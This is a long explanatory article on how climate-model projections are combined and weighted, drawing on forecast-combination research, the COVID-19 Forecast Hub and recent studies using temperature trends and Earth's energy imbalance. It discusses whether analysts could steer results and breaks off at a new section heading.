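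The plain average tends to beat estimated weights, but not always. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights and found that two beat the plain average. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone, in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, got good results for euro area growth and inflation by requiring the weights to be positive and add up to 1, which rules out weights such as 118% and −18%.

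Large amounts of data also help. Entrants in M4, a later forecasting competition, had to predict 100,000 series. The method that came second weighted nine simple models using 42 features of each series, such as its trend. It learned the weighting rules from the whole collection instead of estimating weights separately for each series. Wang and colleagues report that a plain average still came third for the yearly series.

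*The Simulacrum* (2026) describes another way to address the shortage of data, which is to train a neural network on artificial series made by mixing two forecasting models in known proportions. Because the right weights are known for every series, researchers can generate as many training examples as they need. The method resembles a perfect-model test and has the same weakness, since the training helps only if real data behave like the artificial series.

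*From Many Models, One* (2025) uses methods that update the weights as new outcomes arrive. These methods put a mathematical limit on the combination's total error over time, even if the individual forecasts are wrong on average. They are useful for economic forecasts issued every quarter, but not for a projection for 2100.

### Medians, trimmed means and smaller groups

Forecasters can also limit the influence of extreme forecasts without estimating any weights, by using the median, a trimmed mean or a winsorized mean. A trimmed mean drops an equal number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. A winsorized mean replaces those values with the nearest remaining ones before averaging.

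| Rule | Invented ensemble (°C) | If model F projected 6.4°C (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Winsorized mean | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Trimmed mean, without A and F | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Median | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The evidence doesn't clearly favour any one rule for combining forecasts. Wang and colleagues cite studies that support the mean, others that support the median and one that found no significant difference. Trimmed and winsorized means look most useful when the individual forecasts vary widely.

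Another option is to choose a few good forecasters and average their forecasts with equal weights. Studies mostly find that this improves accuracy, as long as the chosen forecasters do not all make the same mistakes. Lichtendahl and Winkler therefore remove models that do worse than a very simple benchmark and avoid pairs of models with highly correlated errors.

Quite a small number of forecasters can be enough. Clemen cites one analysis that recommends consulting six to 20, and another in which the first two or three brought most of the improvement. For climate models, Knutti and colleagues found little further gain after about five.

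Elliott and Liao reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They consider sets of forecasts with equally large errors, no negative correlations and no negative best weights. Among these sets, equal weighting does worst when the best rule is to drop some forecasts and average the rest equally. The forecasts to drop are nearly identical to each other, so including them all gives them much of the weight while adding almost no information.

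Choosing which forecasts to keep can introduce errors that outweigh the benefit when few forecasts need to be removed. In simulations with five forecasts and 100 past outcomes, Elliott and Liao chose the group whose average had best fitted those outcomes. When only two forecasts were worth keeping, this lowered the average squared error from 1.66 for the plain average to 1.52. When four were worth keeping, it raised the error slightly, from 1.28 to 1.30.

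### What the COVID-19 forecasts showed

The COVID-19 pandemic tested these rules unusually thoroughly. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of deaths, and soon also of cases, from universities, companies and government teams. It combined them into the forecasts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) reports how well different combinations worked for one to four weeks ahead.

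An untrained ensemble gives every team the same influence, while a trained one uses the teams' past scores. The trained ensembles in the main comparison kept the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave the better ones more weight. A single number, re-estimated every week, set how strongly the weights depended on the scores, much like the width in ClimWIP's formula. The researchers tested a mean and a median version of each type.

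Each team submitted a range of possible values with probabilities. The score penalised ranges that were far from the actual number or needlessly wide, so a lower score was better. For a single-number forecast, the score would be the size of the error. The researchers developed the methods on data up to April 2021, then tested them unchanged on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022.

| Forecasts | Trained ensembles compared with the equal-weighted median |
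|---|---|
| US cases and deaths, development period | better |
| US deaths, test period | better |
| US cases, test period | worse, by about 2,000 points (mean) and 2,400 points (median) |
| European cases and deaths, test period | worse |

Training worked for deaths because some teams were consistently good. Reported cases tend to rise before deaths do, so these teams could often anticipate changes in deaths. Cases had no equally good early signal, and the best team kept changing. In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It then predicted further growth as the wave began to fade, and within weeks it had the worst score. The trained ensemble had raised the model's weight just as its forecasts were getting worse. Something similar happened with another model during the Omicron wave.

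The researchers found that capping any one model's weight at about 20% or 30% would have improved the case forecasts considerably, mostly near the peaks of waves. A cap of 10%, which gives the ten chosen teams equal weight, was too strict. The hub adopted a 30% cap in January 2022, although the researchers caution that they chose it after seeing the results.

Missing forecasts were probably part of the problem in Europe. About half the teams covered only a few countries, so often only a few of the ten best teams overall had forecasts for a given country.

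The most consistent finding was that medians were safer than means. The two usually scored about the same, but the equal-weighted mean occasionally failed badly because one team had submitted an absurd number, sometimes through a software error. In Europe, the mean's average score for death forecasts was about 670 points worse than the median's. Extreme forecasts were sometimes right, though, and automatically removing outliers could have removed the only model that predicted the Delta wave.

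### Why averaging distributions can make them too wide

The COVID-19 teams submitted probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Even when each forecast is well calibrated, their average tends to be too wide, a problem that doesn't arise when combining single numbers.

Suppose a river's level is the sum of contributions from two tributaries, which vary independently, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One forecaster knows only the northern tributary's contribution, and another knows only the southern one's. Each gives a well-calibrated forecast of the river's level with an error variance of 1.

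The average of their central forecasts has an error variance of only 0.5, because each knows what the other doesn't. But if someone averages their probabilities, the resulting distribution has a variance of 1.5 on average, three times too large. It includes each forecaster's own uncertainty and, on top of that, their disagreement. Wang and colleagues give the general formula for equal or unequal weights:

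variance of the pooled distribution = average variance of the forecasts + spread of their central values

Spread among the forecasts adds to the pooled variance but reduces the squared error of the mean, which equals the average squared error of the forecasts minus their spread. This is the identity behind "one model, one vote". When forecasts are well calibrated, their average variance matches their average squared error, so the pooled variance is too large by twice the spread. Diversity therefore improves the central forecast but makes the pooled range too wide.

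If the individual forecasts are overconfident, however, the extra width can be useful. Climate models usually fit this description better. Suppose repeated runs of each model in the invented ensemble gave a standard deviation of 0.1°C. That would understate the uncertainty about the real climate, because it leaves out errors in the model itself. Pooling the six distributions would give a standard deviation of 0.79°C, almost all of it from the differences between models.

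Another method is to average percentiles instead of probabilities, for example by taking the mean of all the forecasters' 95th percentiles. The COVID-19 hub's mean ensembles used this method, and so did the IPCC when it combined three studies for its assessed warming. If two studies give normal distributions with means of 2.5°C and 3.5°C, each with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, averaging their percentiles gives a mean of 3.0°C and the same standard deviation. Averaging their probabilities gives the same mean of 3.0°C but a standard deviation of 0.71°C.

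If two studies draw on different evidence and are both well calibrated, there is no reason to widen the combined range. If they use much the same evidence and still differ by a degree, at least one has probably understated its uncertainty, so the wider range is safer. The three studies behind assessed warming all relied on observed temperatures, so averaging their percentiles could leave out some of the uncertainty about which method is right.

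### Climate scientists have too few outcomes

The forecast combination puzzle concerns weights learned from past scores, and climate scientists have only one record of past warming to learn from. By Elliott and Liao's rule, estimating a separate weight for each of the 33 CMIP6 models that Brunner and colleagues used would require about 640 independent outcomes to keep the added error from estimation to 5%. Weigel and colleagues found that fewer than 20 years of data were not enough to estimate weights for even two seasonal forecasting systems.

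Having thousands of grid points does not solve this problem, because neighbouring points are far from independent. A single El Niño, for example, affects temperatures across much of the world.

This is a strong argument against estimating a separate weight for every climate model, but a weaker one against ClimWIP, where researchers mainly choose how much a model's distance from the observations affects its weight. The COVID-19 hub's trained ensembles were similarly simple and worked well for forecasting deaths.

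Chance can still affect the distances. If a natural fluctuation had lowered the observed trend in the invented ensemble from 0.22°C to 0.19°C per decade, correcting for it would raise model E's share from 3% to 14%.

### Conditions change, but not in the same way

Equal weights also help when the best forecaster keeps changing. *Pooling of Forecasts* (2002) shows that after a sudden shift in the economy, a model that previously added nothing to the others may become the best. So it can make sense to keep models with poor records in the average.

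A climate model that has warmed quickly since 1980 usually continues to do so, whereas the COVID-19 models seemed to change their behaviour from week to week. The climate models' consistency is why past and projected warming were so closely correlated in CMIP6. It also means that unstable rankings are a weaker reason to weight models equally for global temperature than they are in economics or epidemiology.

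But the real climate may not keep following the same pattern. Economic forecasters would notice such a change in their next few scores and could adjust, while climate scientists might need decades to distinguish it from a natural fluctuation.

The experience with forecasts of COVID-19 cases is more relevant to regional rainfall, where past performance is a much poorer guide to future change. A model that has simulated rainfall well may not keep doing so, and weighting all models equally limits the error if it doesn't.

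### Shared errors and near-copies

Correlated errors are common outside climate science too. In Elliott and Liao's survey data, every pair of economic forecasters had positively correlated errors, and most correlations were high. Weighting the forecasters equally still worked well because their errors were similar in size. Shared errors alone are therefore not a reason to prefer unequal weights.

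The important difference is that climate scientists can't always check whether their models are all wrong in the same direction. Much of the theory, including Elliott and Liao's, assumes that the forecasts are right on average. An economist can test this against past outcomes and, if all the forecasts have been half a point too high, subtract half a point. Climate scientists can do something similar for recent warming but not for a feedback that has yet to appear. Plain averages have done well in economics compared with other ways of combining the same forecasts, but that doesn't show that a plain average of climate models will be close to the truth.

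Bates and Granger expected combining forecasts to help less when the forecasts differ in their assumptions than when they use different data. Two economic forecasts may use entirely different data, so each can supply information the other lacks. Climate models rely largely on the same physics and observations and differ mainly in how they represent processes such as clouds, so by Bates and Granger's reasoning, combining them should help less.

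The advice to drop redundant forecasts carries over better to climate models. Elliott and Liao found that a plain average does worst when the set includes a large block of nearly identical forecasts. An ensemble is in a similar position when one centre has submitted many small variations of a model. Researchers can often identify these variations without scores of past accuracy, although the large families in CMIP6 are less clear-cut.

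### What contributors know about each other

An average also loses some of its value if its contributors copy each other. The COVID-19 hub kept all the teams' forecasts in a public repository, where a team could look at other teams' earlier forecasts and move its own towards them, although seeing them also helps a team find mistakes. Ray and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate these effects, but it suggests that combinations can work well even when teams can see each other's forecasts.

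Incentives can also make forecasts differ more. Wang and colleagues describe an analysis of contests in which only the winner receives a prize. Matching everyone else is a poor way to win, so a forecaster's best strategy is to exaggerate what they know that others don't. This makes individual forecasts more extreme but can improve their average.

Modelling centres can see each other's published results and know the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity. If the six teams in the invented ensemble all adjusted their models so that the projections moved halfway towards the mean, the mean would still be 3.1°C, with the same error, but the standard deviation would fall from 0.79°C to 0.39°C. The projection would look twice as precise without any new information. If the teams instead moved towards a published estimate that was wrong, the mean would also become less accurate.

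Economists who keep their forecasts too close to other people's are likely to notice the mistake once the next outcome is known. Climate modellers can't check their long-term projections this way, so agreement between centres is weaker evidence when they know each other's results than when they don't.

### Lessons that carry over

The most useful lesson for climate scientists is that any weighting method should have to beat the plain average on data not used to set the weights. Perfect-model tests are the nearest substitute for this check, although they don't detect errors that the models share.

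Medians and trimmed means are useful checks. If the median differs greatly from the mean, as in the invented ensemble, a few models have a large influence on the result. Outliers among the COVID-19 forecasts were sometimes software errors, but a hot climate model may be the only one that includes an important process. The reason for reducing its influence therefore has to be evidence such as observed warming or past climates, not its distance from the other models. If a model is much worse than the others by that evidence, the research on forecasts supports giving it less weight.

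Experience with estimated weights is another reason to depart only moderately from equal weights. One simple option is to set each model's weight halfway between an equal share and its performance weight. The table shows how the resulting projection for the invented ensemble depends on the observed trend.

| Observed trend (°C per decade) | Performance weights (°C) | Halfway weights (°C) | Equal weights (°C) |
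|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.19 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.22 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The halfway weights still reflect the evidence that E and F warm too fast, but a chance fluctuation in the observed trend changes the projection only half as much as it would with the performance weights. The halfway point is arbitrary, and a researcher with stronger evidence could reasonably move closer to the performance weights.

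## How far the choice of models and yardsticks moves the answer

Staying close to equal weights limits the harm from a misleading observation, but somebody still has to choose which models go into the average and which observations to use as the yardstick for scoring them. Either choice can shift a projection by several tenths of a degree, even if nobody wants a particular result. The size of these unintended shifts matters for judging whether anyone could exploit the choices.

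### Keeping four models out of six

A research group with time to use only four of the six invented models can choose them in 15 ways. Models A to D give an average of 2.6°C of warming by 2100, while C to F give 3.5°C. The table shows the lowest and highest averages for other numbers of models. The last column gives the typical distance from the six-model average of 3.1°C if the group picks its models at random.

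| Models kept | Lowest average (°C) | Highest average (°C) | Typical shift if chosen at random (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.84 | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 2.58 | 3.48 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.47 | 3.73 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 4.15 | 0.50 |

The last column follows from a standard formula for choosing *n* models out of *N*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the full ensemble:

typical shift = *s* × √((*N* − *n*)/(*n* × (*N* − 1)))

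The formula also works for real ensembles. Under very high emissions, the 90% range of the CMIP6 models is 3.6°C to 6.5°C, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9°C. The average of five models picked at random from 40 would typically differ from the full average by almost 0.4°C, about as much as the plain CMIP6 average differs from the IPCC's assessed warming.

### Scenarios that some models skipped

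Missing models can also distort comparisons between scenarios, as Knutti and colleagues found with the apparently wider ranges of CMIP3's lower-emission scenarios.

The invented ensemble shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a second, higher-emissions scenario raises every model's warming by a quarter, but nobody has run models E and F under it.

| Scenario and models | Average warming (°C) | Standard deviation (°C) |
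|---|---|---|
| Original scenario, all six models | 3.1 | 0.79 |
| Higher emissions, all six models | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| Higher emissions, A to D only | 3.2 | 0.32 |

Comparing all the available runs gives the impression that the extra emissions add only 0.1°C, when they really add 0.8°C. It also makes the warming under higher emissions look far more certain than it is. Using only models A to D for both scenarios gives 0.6°C, which is much closer but still too low because the two missing models respond most strongly.

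Observations can't fully correct for an unrepresentative set of models. Knutti and colleagues consider them too weak a constraint to reliably widen or narrow the ensemble's range. Early studies of CMIP7 could also end up with an unrepresentative set, because centres are delivering their runs at different times.

### Five models instead of 40

Many climate impact studies use only four or five climate models. Crop studies have differed widely in the models they used, often choosing them based on what data were available. The first phase of ISIMIP, an international comparison of impact models, made its studies consistent by giving them all the same five CMIP5 models, but it chose these five partly because their data were available.

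McSweeney and Jones (2016) examined this set in *How representative is the spread of climate projections* and cautioned that studies based on a few models may miss a significant part of the plausible range of future change.

As a rough illustration of how much a small set can miss, if 40 models had evenly spaced projections, five picked at random would cover 70% of the full range on average, and there would be a 57% chance that they included none of the four hottest. With ten models, the average coverage would rise to 86% and the chance of missing all four would fall to 30%. A set that covers temperature well may still cover rainfall badly, because the two are often only weakly related.

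Researchers can instead choose the models deliberately. McSweeney, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting CMIP5 GCMs for downscaling over multiple regions*, first rejected three models that simulated important regional features too poorly. They then looked for a subset of the rest that covered the widest possible range of changes in temperature and rainfall across three continental-scale regions.

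Such a subset is good for testing whether a plan would survive very different climates, but it exaggerates how common the extremes are. In the invented ensemble, models A, C and F cover the full range and happen to have the same average as all six, 3.1°C. But their standard deviation is 0.94°C instead of 0.79°C, because two of the three are extreme models. WCRP's *Inflated uncertainty in multimodel based regional climate projections*, a study of 39 CMIP5 models, warns that selecting models to represent the regional spread can lead people to spend too much on adaptation. It advises researchers to explain and justify their selection.

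### A higher observed trend

Changing the yardstick can move the result as much as changing the models. The next table keeps the six invented models' past trends but assumes an observed trend higher than 0.19°C per decade. The performance weights have the same width as before, 0.05°C per decade.

| Observed trend (°C per decade) | Share of B, C and D | Share of E and F | Weighted mean (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
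| 0.19 | 92% | 3% | 2.7 |
| 0.22 | 82% | 17% | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 44% | 56% | 3.5 |

An increase of 0.06°C per decade makes the two hot models, previously outliers, the most influential part of the ensemble and moves the weighted mean from well below the unweighted average to well above it.

Real estimates of the trend differ by even more. Tokarska and colleagues used 0.19°C per decade for 1981–2017, while CleanTechnica's *How a record high energy imbalance is driving global warming* (2026), by scientists who compile yearly climate indicators, gives a current rate of 0.27°C per decade. But a researcher who switches to recent years has to use the models' trends for those years too, and many of these are also higher. The weights change only if the observed trend changes relative to the models' trends, so the effect in practice is smaller than in the table.

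### Weights from nine years of temperatures

Most published weights based on warming up to 2014 or a few years later lower the projections, as Brunner and colleagues' did. Weights based on more recent temperatures can raise them. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) weighted 37 CMIP6 models by how well they fit the observed temperatures of 2016–2024, and its projections were higher than those of the unweighted models.

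They used a measure called TCRE, the warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people emit. It is useful because warming grows almost in proportion to total emissions. Their method has four steps:

1. **Fit a line for each model.** The line is temperature = α + β × total emissions, where the slope β is the model's TCRE. The fit allows for unusually warm or cold years that carry over into the next.
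2. **Compare it with observations.** The researchers use each model's line to predict the nine observed temperatures and calculate the average squared error that remains, σ².
3. **Calculate the weight.** It is proportional to (σ²)^(−*n*/2), where *n* is the number of years. With nine years, this is 1 divided by σ to the ninth power.
4. **Combine the slopes.** The weighted average gives the best estimate, and the differences between the models contribute to its uncertainty.

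The ninth power makes the weights sensitive to small differences. A model whose typical error is 10% larger than another's gets only 42% as much weight. Five models ended up with 42% of the total weight between them, and seven had almost none.

The weighted TCRE was 0.58°C, compared with the IPCC's 0.45°C. Jiang and colleagues then simulated 1,000 possible future emissions paths based on current trends and calculated the warming with both estimates.

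| Estimate of TCRE | Median temperature in 2100 (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted CMIP6 models | 2.67 | 2.12–3.34 |
| IPCC | 2.39 | 1.73–3.16 |

The two projections differ less in 2100 than they do in TCRE because both start from today's temperature, so only future warming is 29% greater.

Part of the gap may arise regardless of the weights, because the two estimates are not fully comparable. The IPCC's TCRE is meant to measure warming from carbon dioxide alone. The simulated temperatures also include warming from methane and from falling aerosol pollution, and a line whose only input is carbon dioxide emissions attributes that warming to carbon dioxide. The weights also did not simply favour the hottest models, since the best-scoring ones have slopes near the middle of the ensemble.

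In one comparison, the paper also overstates the precision of the IPCC's estimate of TCRE. It gives the 90% range as 0.27–0.63°C, but the standard deviation it reports, 0.18°C, implies a 90% range of 0.15–0.75°C.

### What nine years can support

A nine-year record contains very little information about the trend. Suppose natural fluctuations typically move a year's global temperature by 0.1°C and are unrelated from one year to the next. The uncertainty of a straight-line trend then depends strongly on the length of the record:

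| Length of record | Standard error of the trend (°C per decade) |
|---|---|
| 9 years | 0.13 |
| 24 years | 0.03 |
| 44 years | 0.01 |

Over nine years, the standard error is about twice the change that moved the invented ensemble's weighted mean from 2.7°C to 3.5°C. A strong El Niño also made the end of the record unusually warm, coinciding with the record-high temperatures of 2023 and 2024. Jiang and colleagues' score is somewhat steadier than a trend because it also counts errors in each year's temperature.

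The random choice of runs can strongly affect a model's weight. For each model with several runs, the study's main result uses one picked at random. The American model GISS-E2-1-G came first with a weight of 0.11. Using all the runs lowered its weight to 0.06 but changed the median for 2100 by only 0.01°C, so the combined projection was much more stable than the ranking of the models.

They also tested the method four times by setting the weights with data up to 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021 and predicting later temperatures up to 2024. The predictions were accurate and the ranges were wide enough. But these tests can hardly distinguish a TCRE of 0.58°C from one of 0.45°C. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so after six years the warming predicted by the two values differs by only 0.03°C, much less than a typical natural fluctuation.

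In another test, the method reproduced the warming of 1961–2014 fairly well. This period is longer, but modellers already knew its temperatures when they developed the models.

The study is therefore good evidence that recent temperatures don't require a projection below the plain average, but weaker evidence that the IPCC's projection is too low.

### New years or a new starting date?

Adding the same recent years to a longer record has much less effect. In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) used 31 CMIP6 models to estimate the real climate's TCR from warming since 1975. Moving the end of the record from 2019 to 2024 raised their best estimate by less than 0.05°C, to 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28°C to 2.33°C. They conclude that the record heat of 2023 and 2024 doesn't justify a higher range.

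Their estimate is about 0.1°C higher than those of similar earlier studies, mainly because they used newer temperature data, which show more warming this century. So revising old temperatures changed the estimate more than adding five more years of data did.

The estimate also depends on which years the trend covers. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, used the same basic method but first removed an estimate of natural fluctuations from the models and the observations. The trend for 1981–2024 gave a TCR of 1.8°C, and the trend for 2001–2024 gave 2.0°C. They also found that using trends ending in 2014 had made earlier estimates about 0.3°C too low, partly because natural fluctuations had slowed the warming.

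Starting the trend later gives the hot recent years more influence but also makes the trend more uncertain. Gyuleva and colleagues can't rule out that the whole difference between 1.8°C and 2.0°C is due to chance.

### Evidence from the Earth's energy imbalance

The CERES satellite instruments provide a very different yardstick. They measure how much sunlight the Earth reflects and how much heat it gives off. Their record of the energy imbalance, the growing gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and what it loses, begins in 2001.

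Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that the total imbalance is a poor guide to climate sensitivity, but that its two parts, the heat the Earth gives off and the sunlight it absorbs, are more informative. As the surface warms, it gives off more heat, but snow and ice also melt and clouds can change, so the Earth absorbs more sunlight. In a sensitive model, both changes tend to be large, and they partly cancel in the total.

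Suppose that in one model, absorbed sunlight rises by 0.2 watts per square metre per decade and heat loss falls by 0.1 watts. In another, absorbed sunlight rises by 0.9 watts and heat loss rises by 0.6 watts. The imbalance grows by 0.3 watts in both, although the models behave very differently.

The satellites show large changes in both parts. For 2001–2023, every model with an ECS of 2.93°C or less fell outside the observed range. This result counts against cool models, whereas the usual objection is to hot ones. In the invented ensemble, dropping the two coolest models instead of the two hottest raises the average from 2.6°C to 3.5°C.

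Myhre and colleagues considered two other explanations for the mismatch:

- **The pattern of ocean warming.** They looked at simulations that used the observed sea temperatures. The less sensitive models came closer to the satellite data, but their trends were still well below the observed ones.
- **Aerosols.** To bring models with an ECS of 2.5°C into line with the satellites' trend in sunlight, the models would have to underestimate the warming effect of cleaner air by at least half. The researchers consider this unlikely.

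The result is stronger evidence against low sensitivity than for very high sensitivity. Models with an ECS of 4°C or more had widely different trends, so the satellite data don't show which of them is best.

Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, looked at the average size of the imbalance as well as its trend. Some models gain or lose energy through errors in their calculations, so the researchers first subtracted each model's imbalance in a pre-industrial run. Of 30 CMIP6 models, 13 matched the observed size for 2001–2025 and 10 matched the trend. The relationship between size and sensitivity suggests that models with an ECS of 3°C to 5°C simulate the imbalance best. The usual ECS screen of 2.5°C to 4°C would exclude the models in this group with an ECS above 4°C.

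The number of runs also affected the comparison. Myhre and colleagues plotted one run per model, and the observed imbalance in 2023 was higher than in any of those runs for that year. Bimpiri and colleagues used 239 runs, and their range included the observed 2023 value. A single run can miss a peak that another run of the same model would produce by chance.

### When two yardsticks disagree

Gyuleva and colleagues compared temperature and energy directly, using the same set of models. For energy, they combined each model's trends in sunlight and heat loss into a single number.

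| Yardstick, before removing natural fluctuations | Best estimate of TCR (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature trend, 1981–2024 | 1.7 | 1.2–2.2 |
| Energy trends, 2001–2024 | 2.4 | 1.8–3.0 |

Each best estimate lies outside the other's range, and no model matches both observations. In the simplest energy calculation, warming is proportional to the transient climate response (TCR), so a TCR of 2.4°C instead of 1.7°C gives about 40% more warming from the same increase in greenhouse gases.

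Removing natural fluctuations hardly reduced the disagreement. Using 2001–2024 for both yardsticks brought the estimates closer, and one family of models then matched both. Gyuleva and colleagues think the climate's response may have changed since 2001, or that the models misrepresent the link between temperature and energy. They add that modellers often tune their models to the observed temperature and total imbalance but not, as far as the researchers know, to sunlight and heat loss separately. Checking models against each of these two parts may therefore be a more independent test.

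The proposed new range for the transient climate response (TCR) is 1.9°C to 2.6°C, where the energy and temperature ranges overlap. The upper limit depends on the period used, and would be 2.3°C with temperatures since 1981.

Taking the overlap has a serious weakness, because the overlap narrows as the yardsticks' results diverge. Ranges of 1.0°C to 2.0°C and 1.9°C to 3.0°C overlap only between 1.9°C and 2.0°C, which looks very precise but reflects conflicting evidence. If the models have the link between temperature and energy wrong, the true value could lie outside the overlap. A range that covers both estimates would be safer until researchers find the cause of the conflict.

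### Sea temperatures that rule out the middle

Ricard, Falasca and colleagues (2024), in *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity*, used another yardstick, comparing the models' historical patterns of sea surface temperature with the observed ones. This comparison ruled out models with middling sensitivity, but not those with an ECS below 3°C or of at least 4.5°C. The resulting ranges were 2.35°C to 4.81°C for ECS and 1.53°C to 2.60°C for TCR.

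The real sensitivity could still be in the middle. A model can have a realistic sensitivity but simulate sea temperature patterns poorly, and models with very different sensitivities can reproduce today's monsoons well.

If C and D failed such a test in the invented ensemble, removing them would raise the average only slightly, to 3.25°C. But none of the remaining four models projects a value between 2.5°C and 3.9°C, so separate storylines would be more useful than an average.

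### Which projections move most

The choice of yardstick matters little for the next decade or two, because most of the warming by then has already happened. It matters much more for 2100, especially if emissions stay high. The gap of 0.13°C between Jiang and colleagues' TCRE and the IPCC's shows how this works:

| Further emissions (billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) | Difference in projected warming (°C) |
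|---|---|
| 600, about 15 years at the current rate | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 2,150, roughly the central path to 2100 in the study | 0.28 |
| 4,000 | 0.52 |

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each source of uncertainty contributes to the variance of their projection for 2100. Uncertainty in the TCRE and the other values in the fitted lines contributed 43%, future emissions 36%, and fluctuations around the lines 21%.

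The choice of models and yardsticks usually moves the upper end of a projected range more than the centre, as happened with ClimWIP. Regional projections can change even more, to the point where models disagree about whether a quantity will increase or decrease.

In *Uncertainty in wind and solar projections*, Effenberger and Knutti (2026) used 31 combinations of six global models and six regional ones to study the Alps and surrounding areas. Regional models calculate the climate of a smaller area on a finer grid. For both wind and sunshine, some combinations projected an increase by the middle of the century under very high emissions, and others projected a decrease. Changes in wind depended mostly on the global model, except in the mountains. For sunshine, the regional model mattered more in spring and summer, and the global one in autumn and winter.

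To check whether their main findings about where the uncertainty comes from depended on the selection, the researchers repeated the analysis with two sets of 15 combinations. One set had the highest correlation with past weather data and the other had the smallest average errors. The sets differed, but the main findings stayed the same. The projections still vary between combinations, so an energy company that relied on a single one could plan for more wind when most of the others project less.

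## Can the result be steered, and what would prevent it?

The choice of models and observations can noticeably change a projection, so someone who wanted a higher or lower figure could look for choices that produce it. Critics have accused climate scientists of biased forecasting for almost 20 years, and climate scientists have accused some of those critics of selecting evidence that suits them. These disputes are hard to settle because there may also be a good reason for a choice that gives a convenient result.

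### The argument for suspicion

The case for distrusting a combined projection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Including different models changes the result.
2. Several rules for including models are defensible.
3. Analysts can see the results before they settle on a rule.
4. Analysts have expectations or interests concerning the result.
5. A published projection may therefore reflect the analyst as well as the climate.

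Keeping four of the six invented models can give a projection anywhere from 2.6°C to 3.5°C, depending on which four are kept. But an analyst who kept only C to F would have to explain why they dropped B, which matches the past trend well. The selection rules with a reasonable justification give between 2.6°C and 3.1°C, so having to defend the choice cuts the range an analyst can steer within by almost half.

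The number of defensible rules for choosing models depends on the quantity being projected. For global temperature, evidence from past warming and ancient climates rules out some choices. For rainfall in a single region, there is often little evidence to favour one selection over another, so an analyst has much more freedom.

CMIP's archive is public, and anyone with the data can calculate a dozen averages before publishing one. Suppose that several equally good rules give unrelated results that scatter around the same value, with a standard deviation of 0.2°C. An analyst who always publishes the lowest result will on average be too low by the following amount:

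| Rules tried | Average error (°C) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.31 |

Real rules share many of the same models, so trying more of them usually adds less than this.

Manski argues that science rewards strong, novel findings and that the public rewards simple analyses with clear recommendations. Both incentives encourage analysts to express certainty more than to report a high or low figure. An analyst who gives in to them may publish a reasonable average with too narrow a range around it.

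The premises show only that steering is possible. Showing that it happened in a particular study would take further evidence, such as unpublished results from rules the analyst abandoned, or a standard the analyst applied to some models but not to others.

### Choosing on purpose, by habit or by accident

Manski calls choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy." An analyst can also reach the expected answer without intending to. For example, an analyst might expect about 2.6°C from the invented ensemble. The plain average is 3.1°C, which seems high, so the analyst looks for a problem and finds that E and F share code. Giving them one vote between them lowers the result to 2.9°C. That still seems high, so the analyst looks again and finds that both models exceed the observed trend. Dropping them gives the expected 2.6°C, so the analyst stops looking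 for problems.

Each step has a good reason, but checking only the surprising results introduces bias. A colleague who expected 3.1°C would have accepted the first result.

A projection can also shift by accident, for example because a centre submitted three versions of its model or missed a deadline. Nobody chose the outcome, so a promise to set the rules in advance wouldn't prevent such a shift.

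### The audit of the IPCC's projections

In *Global Warming* (2007), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, compared the IPCC's work with a checklist of 140 forecasting principles. They considered 127 of the principles relevant, found enough information to rate 89, and judged that the IPCC had violated 72.

Some of these principles protect directly against steering. Forecasters should list their selection criteria before choosing methods, set the criteria for evaluating methods before analysing the data, and describe their own possible biases. But Green and Armstrong drew a much stronger conclusion, that claims of future warming have "no more credence" than claims of future cooling.

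The audit had weaknesses of its own. Green and Armstrong were the only raters, both had helped develop the checklist software, and each spent only about an hour scoring the report after reading it. They had invited others to do their own audits, but nobody had. They rated the IPCC's chapter on evaluating models, but the projections are in a different chapter.

The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt replied on the blog RealClimate in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (Gavin, 2007). He objected that Green and Armstrong had apparently read only one chapter and spoken to none of the roughly 20 modelling groups. They had also given the models the lowest score for testing on new data, although modellers had tested them on ancient climates and had predicted the cooling from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo before temperatures fell.

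Schmidt mainly argued that climate models are physical, not statistical. A statistical model learns from past temperatures, so a forecaster can hold some back to test it. A climate model calculates temperature from physics. In the comments, Schmidt added that modellers don't change their assumptions to better match past behaviour. That is too sweeping, since modellers often tune uncertain values to observations, in some cases including observed warming.

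### Who chooses the test?

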